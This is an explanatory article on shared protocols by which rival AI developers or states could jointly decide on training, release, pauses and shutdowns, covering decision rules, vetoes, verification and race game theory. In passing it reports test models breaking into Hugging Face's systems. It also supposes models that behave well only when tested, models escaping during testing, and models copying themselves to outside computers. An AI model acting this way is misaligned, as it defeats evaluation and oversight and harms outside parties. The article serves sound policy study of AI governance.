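# Joint decisions on AI safety: operating protocols shared by several developers or states

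## What do rival AI developers or states need to decide together?

A joint operating protocol is an agreed procedure by which several parties, usually rival AI companies or states, make a safety-critical decision together or limit what each may decide alone. A safety-critical decision is a decision to train, use internally, release, pause, shut down or disclose, where a mistake could harm people outside the deciding party. Most of these protocols are only proposals. The idea moved from research papers into the news in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all called for AI development to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Each of them had the power to slow only his own company.

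Their companies are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable. Training means feeding a program enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, to improve its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so if a thief copies them, the developer loses control of the model. "Compute" refers both to the computing work needed to train and run models, which engineers count in arithmetic operations, and to the chips that do it.

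Developers test their models with capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. METR, an organisation that runs such tests, compared the companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that each one sets capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons or for cyberattacks. A developer usually gives a new model to its own staff first (internal use) and to customers later (public release). Internal use matters too, because staff use each model to build the next. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code that entered the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

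### Why acting alone may not be enough

One company's mistake can harm another. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the AI platform Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic originally promised to pause development on its own if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops to add safeguards while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. The world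 could end up less safe than before.

A lab or country that slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies therefore signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. They called this "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

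The argument deserves some suspicion, since it gives whoever makes it an excuse not to stop first. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. In June 2026 the company wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

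Companies can also stop alone. In September 2026 OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. But Amodei estimated that holding back the model Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic a good part of its several-month lead.

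Only some safety measures call for a joint decision. A developer can start keeping its own models from escaping without anyone's agreement, and this makes those models less dangerous whatever its rivals do. But it doesn't reduce the risk from rivals' models, and each further month of delay hurts the developer more. The case for deciding jointly is strongest where a measure takes a long time and is expensive, and where one careless party can undo it.

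### The decisions that rivals might share

| Decision | Who bears the harm if one party decides badly |
|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | People with no connection to the developer, if the model escapes during testing or a thief copies the weights |
| Using a new model for AI research | Everyone who later relies on the successor models, if the new model passes its flaws on to them |
| Releasing a model | Victims of attacks that the model helps someone carry out, in any country |
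| Pausing | The public, if the pause comes too late; people waiting for a cure or another benefit, if it was needless |
| Shutting a model down | Owners of the systems it is damaging, if the developer hesitates; customers who depend on it, if the alarm was false |
| Disclosing a dangerous finding | Users of the flawed technology, whom early disclosure exposes to attackers and late disclosure leaves undefended |
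| Warning others of an incident | The next developer to make the same mistake, and whoever that mistake hurts |

The harm from a needless pause is easy to forget. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, gives this harm full weight in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) but still asks for a slowdown.

Some joint decisions also require the parties to give up much more than others. An incident channel, a standing line by which one party warns another of a serious AI incident, is among the easier things to agree on because a warning takes only a phone call and some embarrassment, whereas a company that pauses can lose its lead.

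Anthropic's latest steps show that when a company decides alone to delay training, rivals that might match the delay can lack the dates they need to do so. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. Outsiders also won't see when training begins.

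Rivals that find the same security flaw need to decide together whether and when to disclose it, even if they never planned to, because secrecy protects people only while everyone who has found the flaw keeps quiet. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography, the codes that protect online activity. They had reported these to the US government and were consulting it on "what to disclose and when", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

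### The seven parts of a protocol

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 fills in more of the procedure. As Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and the others receive notice. They stop similar work too, an investigation follows, and everyone resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds. The scheme leaves open how a party may leave. A complete protocol has seven parts:

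1. The trigger is the observable event or test result that sets the protocol in motion.
2. Notification settles who must tell whom, how quickly, and in how much detail.
3. The decision rule turns the parties' separate judgements into one decision. It may demand unanimity or a majority, or it may be a k-of-n rule, under which at least k of the n parties must agree before an action can happen.
4. The required action is what each party must then do, or stop doing.
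5. Verification is the means by which the parties establish that the others are keeping the agreement.
6. The conditions for resuming say what must be true before the restriction ends.
7. Exit covers how a party may leave, on what grounds and after how much notice.

In a hypothetical case, three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have signed a protocol, and Ash is halfway through training a new model. An outside evaluator tests every large model at fixed points during training. One test measures how much the model helps people with an undergraduate science degree towards making a biological weapon. Ash's model scores 31 points, which triggers the protocol because the agreed limit is 20. The trigger carries some authority because the three companies chose the test and the limit before anyone knew whose model would fail.

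Ash tells the other two within 24 hours which test its model failed and by how much. It does not send them the weights or the training method, because either would give them a commercial advantage, and sharing the weights would also spread the capability that caused the alarm.

Birch has doubts. It suspects that the test questions had leaked into Ash's training data, which would make the score meaningless. Cedar believes the result, and so does Ash. Their decision rule requires two of three, so the finding stands. Under a rule of unanimity Birch could have blocked it. (Which rule suits which decision is a large question in itself.)

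Ash now stops training the model and ends its own staff's access to it. Birch and Cedar, which are each training a model of similar size, stop as well. All three continue selling their existing products and doing safety research.

Birch never believed in the danger, so the others have good reason to wonder whether it has really stopped. Each company therefore hosts embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with long-term access similar to an employee's. They read the computing clusters' records and tell the other parties only whether a forbidden training run is in progress. Without these reports, Cedar might restart in secret just because it feared that Birch already had.

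Ash spends two months adding safeguards. An outside team then gets 30 days to try to extract the dangerous help from the model, as the conditions for resuming require. The team fails, two of the three companies accept its report, and all three resume work.

Suppose, though, that a fourth developer, which never signed, announces a model of the same size during those months, and Birch wants to leave. The exit clause allows this if Birch gives written reasons and four months' notice, and keeps to the pause until the notice runs out.

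The four months come from a proposal for states in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke considers a country outside an agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, so a member that gives notice when construction starts should be free to act by the time the outsider finishes. The figure will soon be out of date if construction speeds up.

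Two of the seven parts are harder to write than the example suggests. One is the trigger, which has to be something the parties can observe, and the most important dangers are hard to define that way. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research. The company revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, and noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Three rivals are unlikely to find it easier to agree on such a threshold than one company has found it to set its own.

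Conditions for resuming raise a related problem, because the parties want to know whether it is safe to go on but can check only a date or a test score without dispute. Finke found that the more faithfully a condition captures the real risk, the harder it generally is to verify. The arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey offer little guidance, since none set out the circumstances in which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty could end. Their provisions on ending deal mainly with a state that wants to leave early.

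### Protocols, standards, regulation and mergers

A rule such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research can take several legal and practical forms. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same wait and each company applied it independently, the three would have a shared standard. Anthropic also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, which would be national regulation because one authority would decide. If the three companies merged, one company would decide without another developer to consult. Under a joint operating protocol, none of the three could start using its new model until, say, one of the other two had seen the test results and agreed.

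The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a shared standard. Its signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the text also says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Under it, an alarming test result at Meta would not oblige Google to act. The European Union's AI Act is regulation. Felstead notes that it requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce risks and submit reports.

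Some arrangements are hard to classify as either separate or joint. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the rival companies sign nothing with each other. Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports that any company's model has failed a test. These contracts together work as a joint protocol, because one company's test result can stop another company's work.

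Anthropic's commitments about competitors look like a protocol that only one developer has joined. If the company has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their level of protection and delay its own work until it has done so. If it is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make such a case itself or believes it has lost its lead. These commitments include triggers and required actions, but Anthropic alone judges whether a trigger has occurred, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell. Notification and verification would supply that information, but both require another party to take part.

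OpenAI promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that the charter defines neither such a project nor what counts as close. The arrangement would also border on a merger, because once one company works for another's project, there may be only one party left to make the decisions.

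States can combine a shared protocol with domestic regulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the compute used in training and track AI chips to check that members comply. The governments would set the cap jointly. Each would then have to impose it by law on its own companies, which would experience it as ordinary regulation.

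## Who should be able to approve, block or stop?

When Ash's model failed its test, Birch thought the score was meaningless, but two votes out of three were enough to make Birch stop training. Without a decision rule, Birch would have continued, and the most optimistic of the three companies would in effect have decided for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several parties can take a step that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgement. Even if no party is selfish or biased, their estimates differ, and if the step is harmful, the party that most underestimates the harm is the one that takes it.

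In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking that a few of them "could do little harm", and they became the country's most hated pest.

The problem grows with the number of parties. If each of N parties independently has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose that any one of five developers can release a dangerous model, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance of a wrong release is about 41%.

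Under a k-of-n rule that requires three of the five to agree, a wrong release takes at least three mistakes at once, and the chance falls to about 0.9%. If all five must agree, the chance is 0.1^5, or 0.001%.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance of allowing a dangerous release | Chance of blocking a safe release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
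| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Parties with no agreement can still reduce the unilateralist's curse. Each can assume that its own estimate is probably the most favourable and require a wider margin before it acts. In one version of the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, the best margin is 0.54 times the typical error for two parties and 1 times for four. When they compared methods for five parties, a majority vote did better still and came close to the result the parties would get if they knew the true value of the step.

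### What a veto costs

The right-hand column of the table shows the opposite mistake, blocking a safe release. Each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release dangerous. Under unanimity, one such mistake is enough to block it, so the chance of a wrongful block is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect a national interest, but others may come from an honest but mistaken estimate of the common good.

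A pause that works only if everyone joins can also be undone by one developer's mistake. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the pause unnecessary, and each is free to ignore it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so. This is the main reason for a rule that binds the minority to the group's decision.

The number of approvals to require depends on how much more harm a wrong release does than a wrong block. If half of all proposed releases are dangerous, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile only if a wrong release does more than nine times as much harm. Requiring five instead of four is worthwhile only if it does more than 729 times as much. If just one proposal in ten is dangerous, these thresholds rise to 81 and 6,561. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the ratio may well exceed even 6,561, particularly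 since a developer can resubmit a blocked release later. For most other models, requiring four approvals out of five seems better than requiring unanimity.

Another objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if one "backtests" their advice, it is unclear that following it would have made the world better off, because mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed brought about much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential to begin with, in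 which case the curse happened to push them in a useful direction.

Neither answer settles the matter, because nobody has counted the cases. But the objection is a good reason to require joint approval only for a short list of decisions that are hard to reverse. It is also a reason to keep warnings off that list, so that a company that believes its rival's model is dangerous can tell the authorities without first getting three votes.

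### When everyone makes the same mistake

The small numbers in the table hold only if the developers make their mistakes independently. The developers might all rely on the same test. Suppose this test misses the danger 5% of the time, and all five developers then wrongly approve the model. Each developer's overall error rate stays at 10%, and its other mistakes are independent. The chance of approving the dangerous model rises from 0.9% to 5.1% under a three-of-five rule, and from 0.001% to 5% if approval must be unanimous.

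Adding more voters would barely help, because the shared test sets a floor of 5%. Adding a second, different test would help. Bostrom and colleagues, who argue for majority voting, likewise say that it reduces a group's bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

Frontier developers may make the same mistakes because they use similar methods, hire from the same small pool of people, and earn money from releases. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead every developer that uses that kind of test. A protocol that requires five signatures on one evaluator's report may therefore give little more protection than the report itself. It would be better for some parties to commission their own tests, even if this leads to more disagreement.

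### Many to start, few to stop

For a single decision, the rule for who can approve also determines who can block. If four of five developers must approve a training run, any two can prevent it. Once the run is under way, the power to stop it may follow a different rule. Suppose all five approve, but two change their minds after seeing the first test results. If halting takes a majority, the run continues even though it could no longer win approval. To be consistent, the protocol would have to let those two stop it.

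The argument for making it easier to stop than to start is that some mistakes can't be undone. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, whereas a needless halt usually just wastes time and money. This argument is strong for short halts in training, but weaker for halting a model that customers already depend on and for halts with no end date.

If too few parties are needed to stop work, false alarms will stop it too often. Suppose the five developers review a run every month, and each has a 1% chance per review of wrongly seeing a danger. If any one of them can halt the run, the chance of at least one needless halt in a year is 45%. If two must agree, the chance is about 1%. The second signature is worth requiring, but it also means that a developer which alone has spotted a real danger can't halt the run. One solution is to let a single developer trigger something less disruptive than a halt,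 such as an investigation.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which must let the inspectors in. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members (31) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Preparations continue in the meantime, because the Council's deliberations may not delay the inspection. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, considers whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

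This is a precedent for giving a single party the right to demand an investigation. It is a weaker precedent for letting a single party stop work, since an inspection burdens the accused far less than a halt in training would.

Five developers couldn't copy the rule word for word either. Three-quarters of five rounds up to four votes, but only three voters remain without the accuser and the accused, so the group could never cancel a request. A small group would have to set the threshold at three-quarters of eligible voters or bring in outsiders.

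States have also been reluctant to use their right to request a challenge inspection. The United States has alleged violations without requesting one, and some officials have worried that the right will stop deterring violations if it goes unused. A state whose accusation proves wrong is publicly embarrassed and may be accused in return. Rival companies would have the same reasons to hold back, so a protocol could lead to too few alarms as well as too many.

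A model that is copying itself to outside computers could do a lot in twelve hours, even though that is fast for diplomats. In such an emergency the parties have to act before they vote. Each developer can keep the right to shut down its own model at once, and the parties can authorise one another in advance to order a brief joint stop. Suppose any one of the five can halt all large training runs for 72 hours, after which the halt ends unless three of them vote to extend it. A false alarm would then stop training for three days. But if the emergency is real and the others do not yet understand it when the 72 hours run out, the halt could end too early.

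The default outcome when a vote produces no decision can matter more than the number of votes required. If two of five developers approve a release, two object and one doesn't reply, the release is blocked under a rule that requires three approvals but goes ahead under a rule that requires three objections to stop it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, inspections go ahead by default. For releases of dangerous models, the safer default is refusal. Choosing a default for pauses is harder, because if a pause lasts until four of five developers agree to end it, any two can prolong it indefinitely.

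### Strategic vetoes and weighted votes

So far the parties have been well-meaning. A developer might also block a rival's model because it wants to launch its own first, or sell its consent for a concession. (Companies that can veto one another's products also invite the charge that they are running a cartel.)

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial crisis, has long operated with a veto. Its members' votes depend mainly on their quotas, the sums they commit to the Fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), most everyday decisions need 50% of the votes and major ones need 85%. The United States has 16.49%, so it can block any major decision alone. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists the decisions that need 85%, including changing quotas, selling gold and expelling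 a member. Suspending a member's voting rights needs 70%.

In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in members' quotas, which takes effect only when members with 85% of quotas have consented in writing. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not, because Congress had not passed the necessary law. The Fund has kept extending the deadline, which takes only a simple majority. The latest extension ran to 15 November 2026 (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). The governors adopted an earlier reform in December 2010, and it took effect in January 2016.

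The delay has done limited damage because the old quotas stay in force and most lenders have extended temporary loans to the Fund. A five-year delay would be much more serious if the parties were trying to tighten a limit on AI training.

A veto can also bring influence over questions that never reach a vote. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* describes how the Fund scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from the US administration, and appointed the US Treasury secretary's former chief of staff to its second-highest post. The veto only partly explains this, since the United States has also committed over $180 billion to the Fund and could leave.

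Intelsat, a satellite organisation that some people propose as a model for a joint AI project, had a way round a lone veto. Its 1971 agreement, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), gave each member of its Board of Governors votes in proportion to investment, counting only the part of the investment share that came from certain uses of the satellites. No Governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the others divided any excess equally. The Board had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a decision of substance could pass in either of two ways:

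- at least four Governors voted for it, and together they held two-thirds of the votes; or
- all the Governors except three voted for it, however few votes they held.

A Governor with 40% of the vote could defeat a proposal under the first test, because the others had only 60% between them. That Governor needed three allies to defeat it under the second test as well. Three large investors could never pass anything without a fourth. Developers that want votes to follow compute or spending could borrow this combination, which gives the biggest party great weight but no veto. A group of five would need a different number, though, because "all except three" would mean only two members.

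A developer's share of the votes can also differ from its influence. Suppose three developers hold 45%, 40% and 15% of the votes. If a decision needs more than half, any two of them can pass it, so the smallest has as much influence as the largest. If it needs two-thirds, the two largest must both agree, and the smallest can't affect the outcome. Luxembourg was once in that position in Europe's Council (Petróczy, 2025, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*).

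Petróczy measured each IMF member's power as its share of all cases in which one member's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. At a threshold of 50%, the United States has 23.26% of this power, well above its share of the votes. At 85% it has 2.91%, the same as Japan, China or Germany, even though it is the only country with a veto. A coalition needs nearly every member to reach 85%, so Japan or Germany can usually block it too by not joining.

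High voting thresholds make members more equal in power mostly by making it hard for anyone to pass a decision. At a 60% threshold, only about 20% of the possible coalitions of IMF members can pass one. For five developers with one vote each, the share is 16 in 32 if a decision needs three votes, 6 in 32 if it needs four, and 1 in 32 if it needs all five.

### Who gets a seat?

The obvious choice is to give votes to the parties that could take the step in question, since they are fairly easy to identify and a limit on AI training achieves little if the strongest developers stay outside. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that this can skew the vote. A party that never built the technology because it judged it too dangerous gets no say, which leaves only those optimistic enough to go ahead. A company that gave up frontier AI training for safety reasons, for example, would lose its vote.

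A party may want to vote but intend to ignore the result. If four countries agree to be bound by a vote and a fifth does not, letting the fifth vote seems unfair, and excluding it gives it a reason to accept the rule. The drawback of excluding it is that its restraint may matter most. A protocol could let such a party see the evidence and speak, and give it a vote once it has signed.

Members' capabilities also change, and their voting shares tend to lag behind. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but it still has only about 6% of IMF votes. Its discontent helped lead it to found a rival development bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. The imbalance at the IMF is hard to correct because any change in quotas requires 85% of the votes,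 and therefore American consent. In 2019 the United States blocked a redistribution that most members supported, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019).

AI developers can overtake one another within months. A protocol that allocates votes by capability therefore needs a formula that automatically updates each party's share of the vote, so that no party can block a cut to its own share. Intelsat recalculated every year how much a member had to invest to have its own seat. Giving each developer one vote avoids this problem, but a company could split in two to gain a second vote.

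People outside the companies also have a claim to a say in these decisions. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which three parties are able to take a step and two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They leave open whether those millions should vote.

Besides fairness, a practical reason to include some outsiders is that they don't profit from releases and so are less likely to share the developers' mistakes. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided its members are right more often than wrong and err independently. Outsiders may do no better than chance if they can't see the test results, but developers will hesitate to show commercial secrets to a large group.

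Some existing institutions give weaker parties some power without giving them control. Intelsat reserved up to five extra seats on its Board for regional groups of at least five small investors, whatever their combined share. These Governors had few votes, but each counted as one person when the Board applied the "all except three" test. An amendment to the IMF's founding treaty needs three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes, so the largest economies can't pass one by themselves. An AI release rule might similarly require approval from four of five developers and from a majority of a panel chosen by governments whose citizens would bear the risk. The panel could block a release that all five developers wanted, but it could not approve one on its own.

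## When does each party gain by keeping the agreement?

A decision rule can require Birch to stop training after it loses a vote, but it doesn't give Birch a reason to obey. If Birch expects to gain by continuing in secret, it may well do so. Ash and Cedar can foresee this, so they may not stop training at all.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes the problem with four payoffs. Suppose Ash and Birch have agreed to pause, and each can either comply or secretly race ahead. For each company:

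- T (temptation) is the payoff from racing while the other complies.
- R (reward) is the payoff when both comply.
- P (punishment) is the payoff when both race.
- S (the "sucker's payoff") is the payoff from complying while the other races.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the highest, followed by R, P and S. Ash's payoff comes first in each cell:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Birch complies | Birch races |
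|---|---|---|
| Ash complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ash races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ash does better by racing, whatever Birch does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Birch complies, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch races. Birch is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both complied.

In a stag hunt, R is higher than T. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

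| Stag hunt | Birch complies | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Ash complies | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Ash races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ash now wants to comply as long as Birch does. But if Ash expects Birch to race, it still does better by racing, so both may race even though neither wants to.

In a stag hunt, an agreement only has to assure each party that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party gains by racing even when it knows its rival has stopped, so the agreement has to penalize cheating.

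But enough assurance can be hard to get. With the payoffs in the second table, Ash should comply if it is at least 50% sure that Birch will. If the payoff for being left behind were −10 instead of 0, Ash would need to be 92% sure.

### Which game is the AI race?

Whether a party gains by keeping the agreement depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares the value of winning, W, with the harm of a catastrophe, D. If nobody builds the dangerous AI, each side gets 0. If one side builds it alone and the chance of catastrophe is p, that side can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative once p exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does better by holding back if the other does too. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is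 a 10% risk, and for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

The harm of losing to a rival doesn't appear in this formula, so the post concludes that fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This holds within the model, but the fear does raise how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If losing is worth −1, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. That threshold rises to 80% if losing is as bad as a catastrophe.

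*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while the other races always loses. The formula leaves out catastrophe because, the paper argues, defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while loss of control is a future one. Some governments may think this way, but that doesn't show they are right.

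### How quickly must cheating come to light?

An agreement can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma if the parties face the same choice repeatedly, because a cheater then risks losing the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose a cheater gets T a month for the L months before anyone notices. From then on everyone races and each party gets P a month, though milder punishments are possible. The discount factor δ measures how much a payoff next month counts compared with the same payoff now.

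Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) for the months before detection, plus δ^L × P/(1 − δ) for the months after. Complying is therefore at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the first table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9 a month, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven, so detection must come within about six months. If T, the payoff from cheating alone, is 10 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 0.78 and detection must come within about two months. If T is above 21, detection after one month is too late.

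A δ of 0.9 may look impatient, since it makes a payoff a year away count for only 28% of its value. But δ also covers the chance that the agreement collapses for some unrelated reason before the payoff arrives. The table shows the slowest detection, in whole months, that still makes complying worthwhile:

| Payoff from cheating alone | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
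| 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | less than 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each party decides whether to keep the agreement based on its own estimate of T. If the parties believe that the winner of the AI race takes everything, they need much faster detection of violations, even if the belief is false.

Detection may also be a matter of chance. If a cheater is either caught in time or wins, cheating brings no expected gain when the probability of being caught is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as before. With the payoffs above, this minimum is 50% when the payoff from cheating is 5 and 78% when it is 10. Gan (2026) uses milder payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock* and gets 32%. At that level, a party that compares expected payoffs has no reason to cheat, but one that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

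Gan also shows that a pause may become harder to keep if chips continue to accumulate while training stops, because a party that restarts in secret can then move faster than it could have at the beginning. In his example, a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of a pause, but two years into the pause it would need only 5.7. After about 19 months, the checks needed to deter a secret restart cost more than the agreement is worth. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start, and the agreement is never worthwhile at his baseline cost of monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the dates.

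A cheater may also keep its lead after the others find out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can hide its progress for a fixed time before it deploys a model. If safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

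Whether the delay matters depends on the risk. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing, however quickly they see each other's progress, because racing is worth more to them. At moderate risk, pacing can hold only if the delay is below a certain limit. At high risk, it can hold with any delay, because the risk outweighs what a firm would gain by racing unseen. Faster detection is therefore most useful in the middle range, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could provide it. Even then, both firms might still race.

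### When information makes things worse

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race, in which the teams have no agreement. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster.

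Take two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and suppose that capability can vary twice as much as safety. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. Teams have less reason to do either when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, and in the model this is always the safest case. Knowing only their own capability can be safer than knowing both teams' capabilities, but the reverse may be true if the teams are less hostile and capability matters less.

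Anyone designing checks on an agreement needs to account for this risk, but it isn't a reason to avoid checking. The risk rises when parties learn how capable a rival is, but to check an agreement they mainly need to know whether the rival has stopped. Evaluators who report only whether a forbidden training run is in progress, like those in the example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, reveal much less about capability.

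*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that race until they stop for good, where each learns of the other's stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, neither gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster. If it is short enough, the race ends, but each firm would rather be the second to stop. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in detection can therefore eliminate the outcome in which both stop at once, and a larger improvement brings it back. When they trust each other very little, every outcome is a race to disaster.

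### A race between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this kind of reasoning to two states trying to build AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, or the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on such AI until scientists agree that it is safe. Their model has four parameters:

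- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes all);
- the cost of losing control of the AI, where a safe win is worth 1;
- uncertainty about what it takes to build such AI, and whether anyone can.

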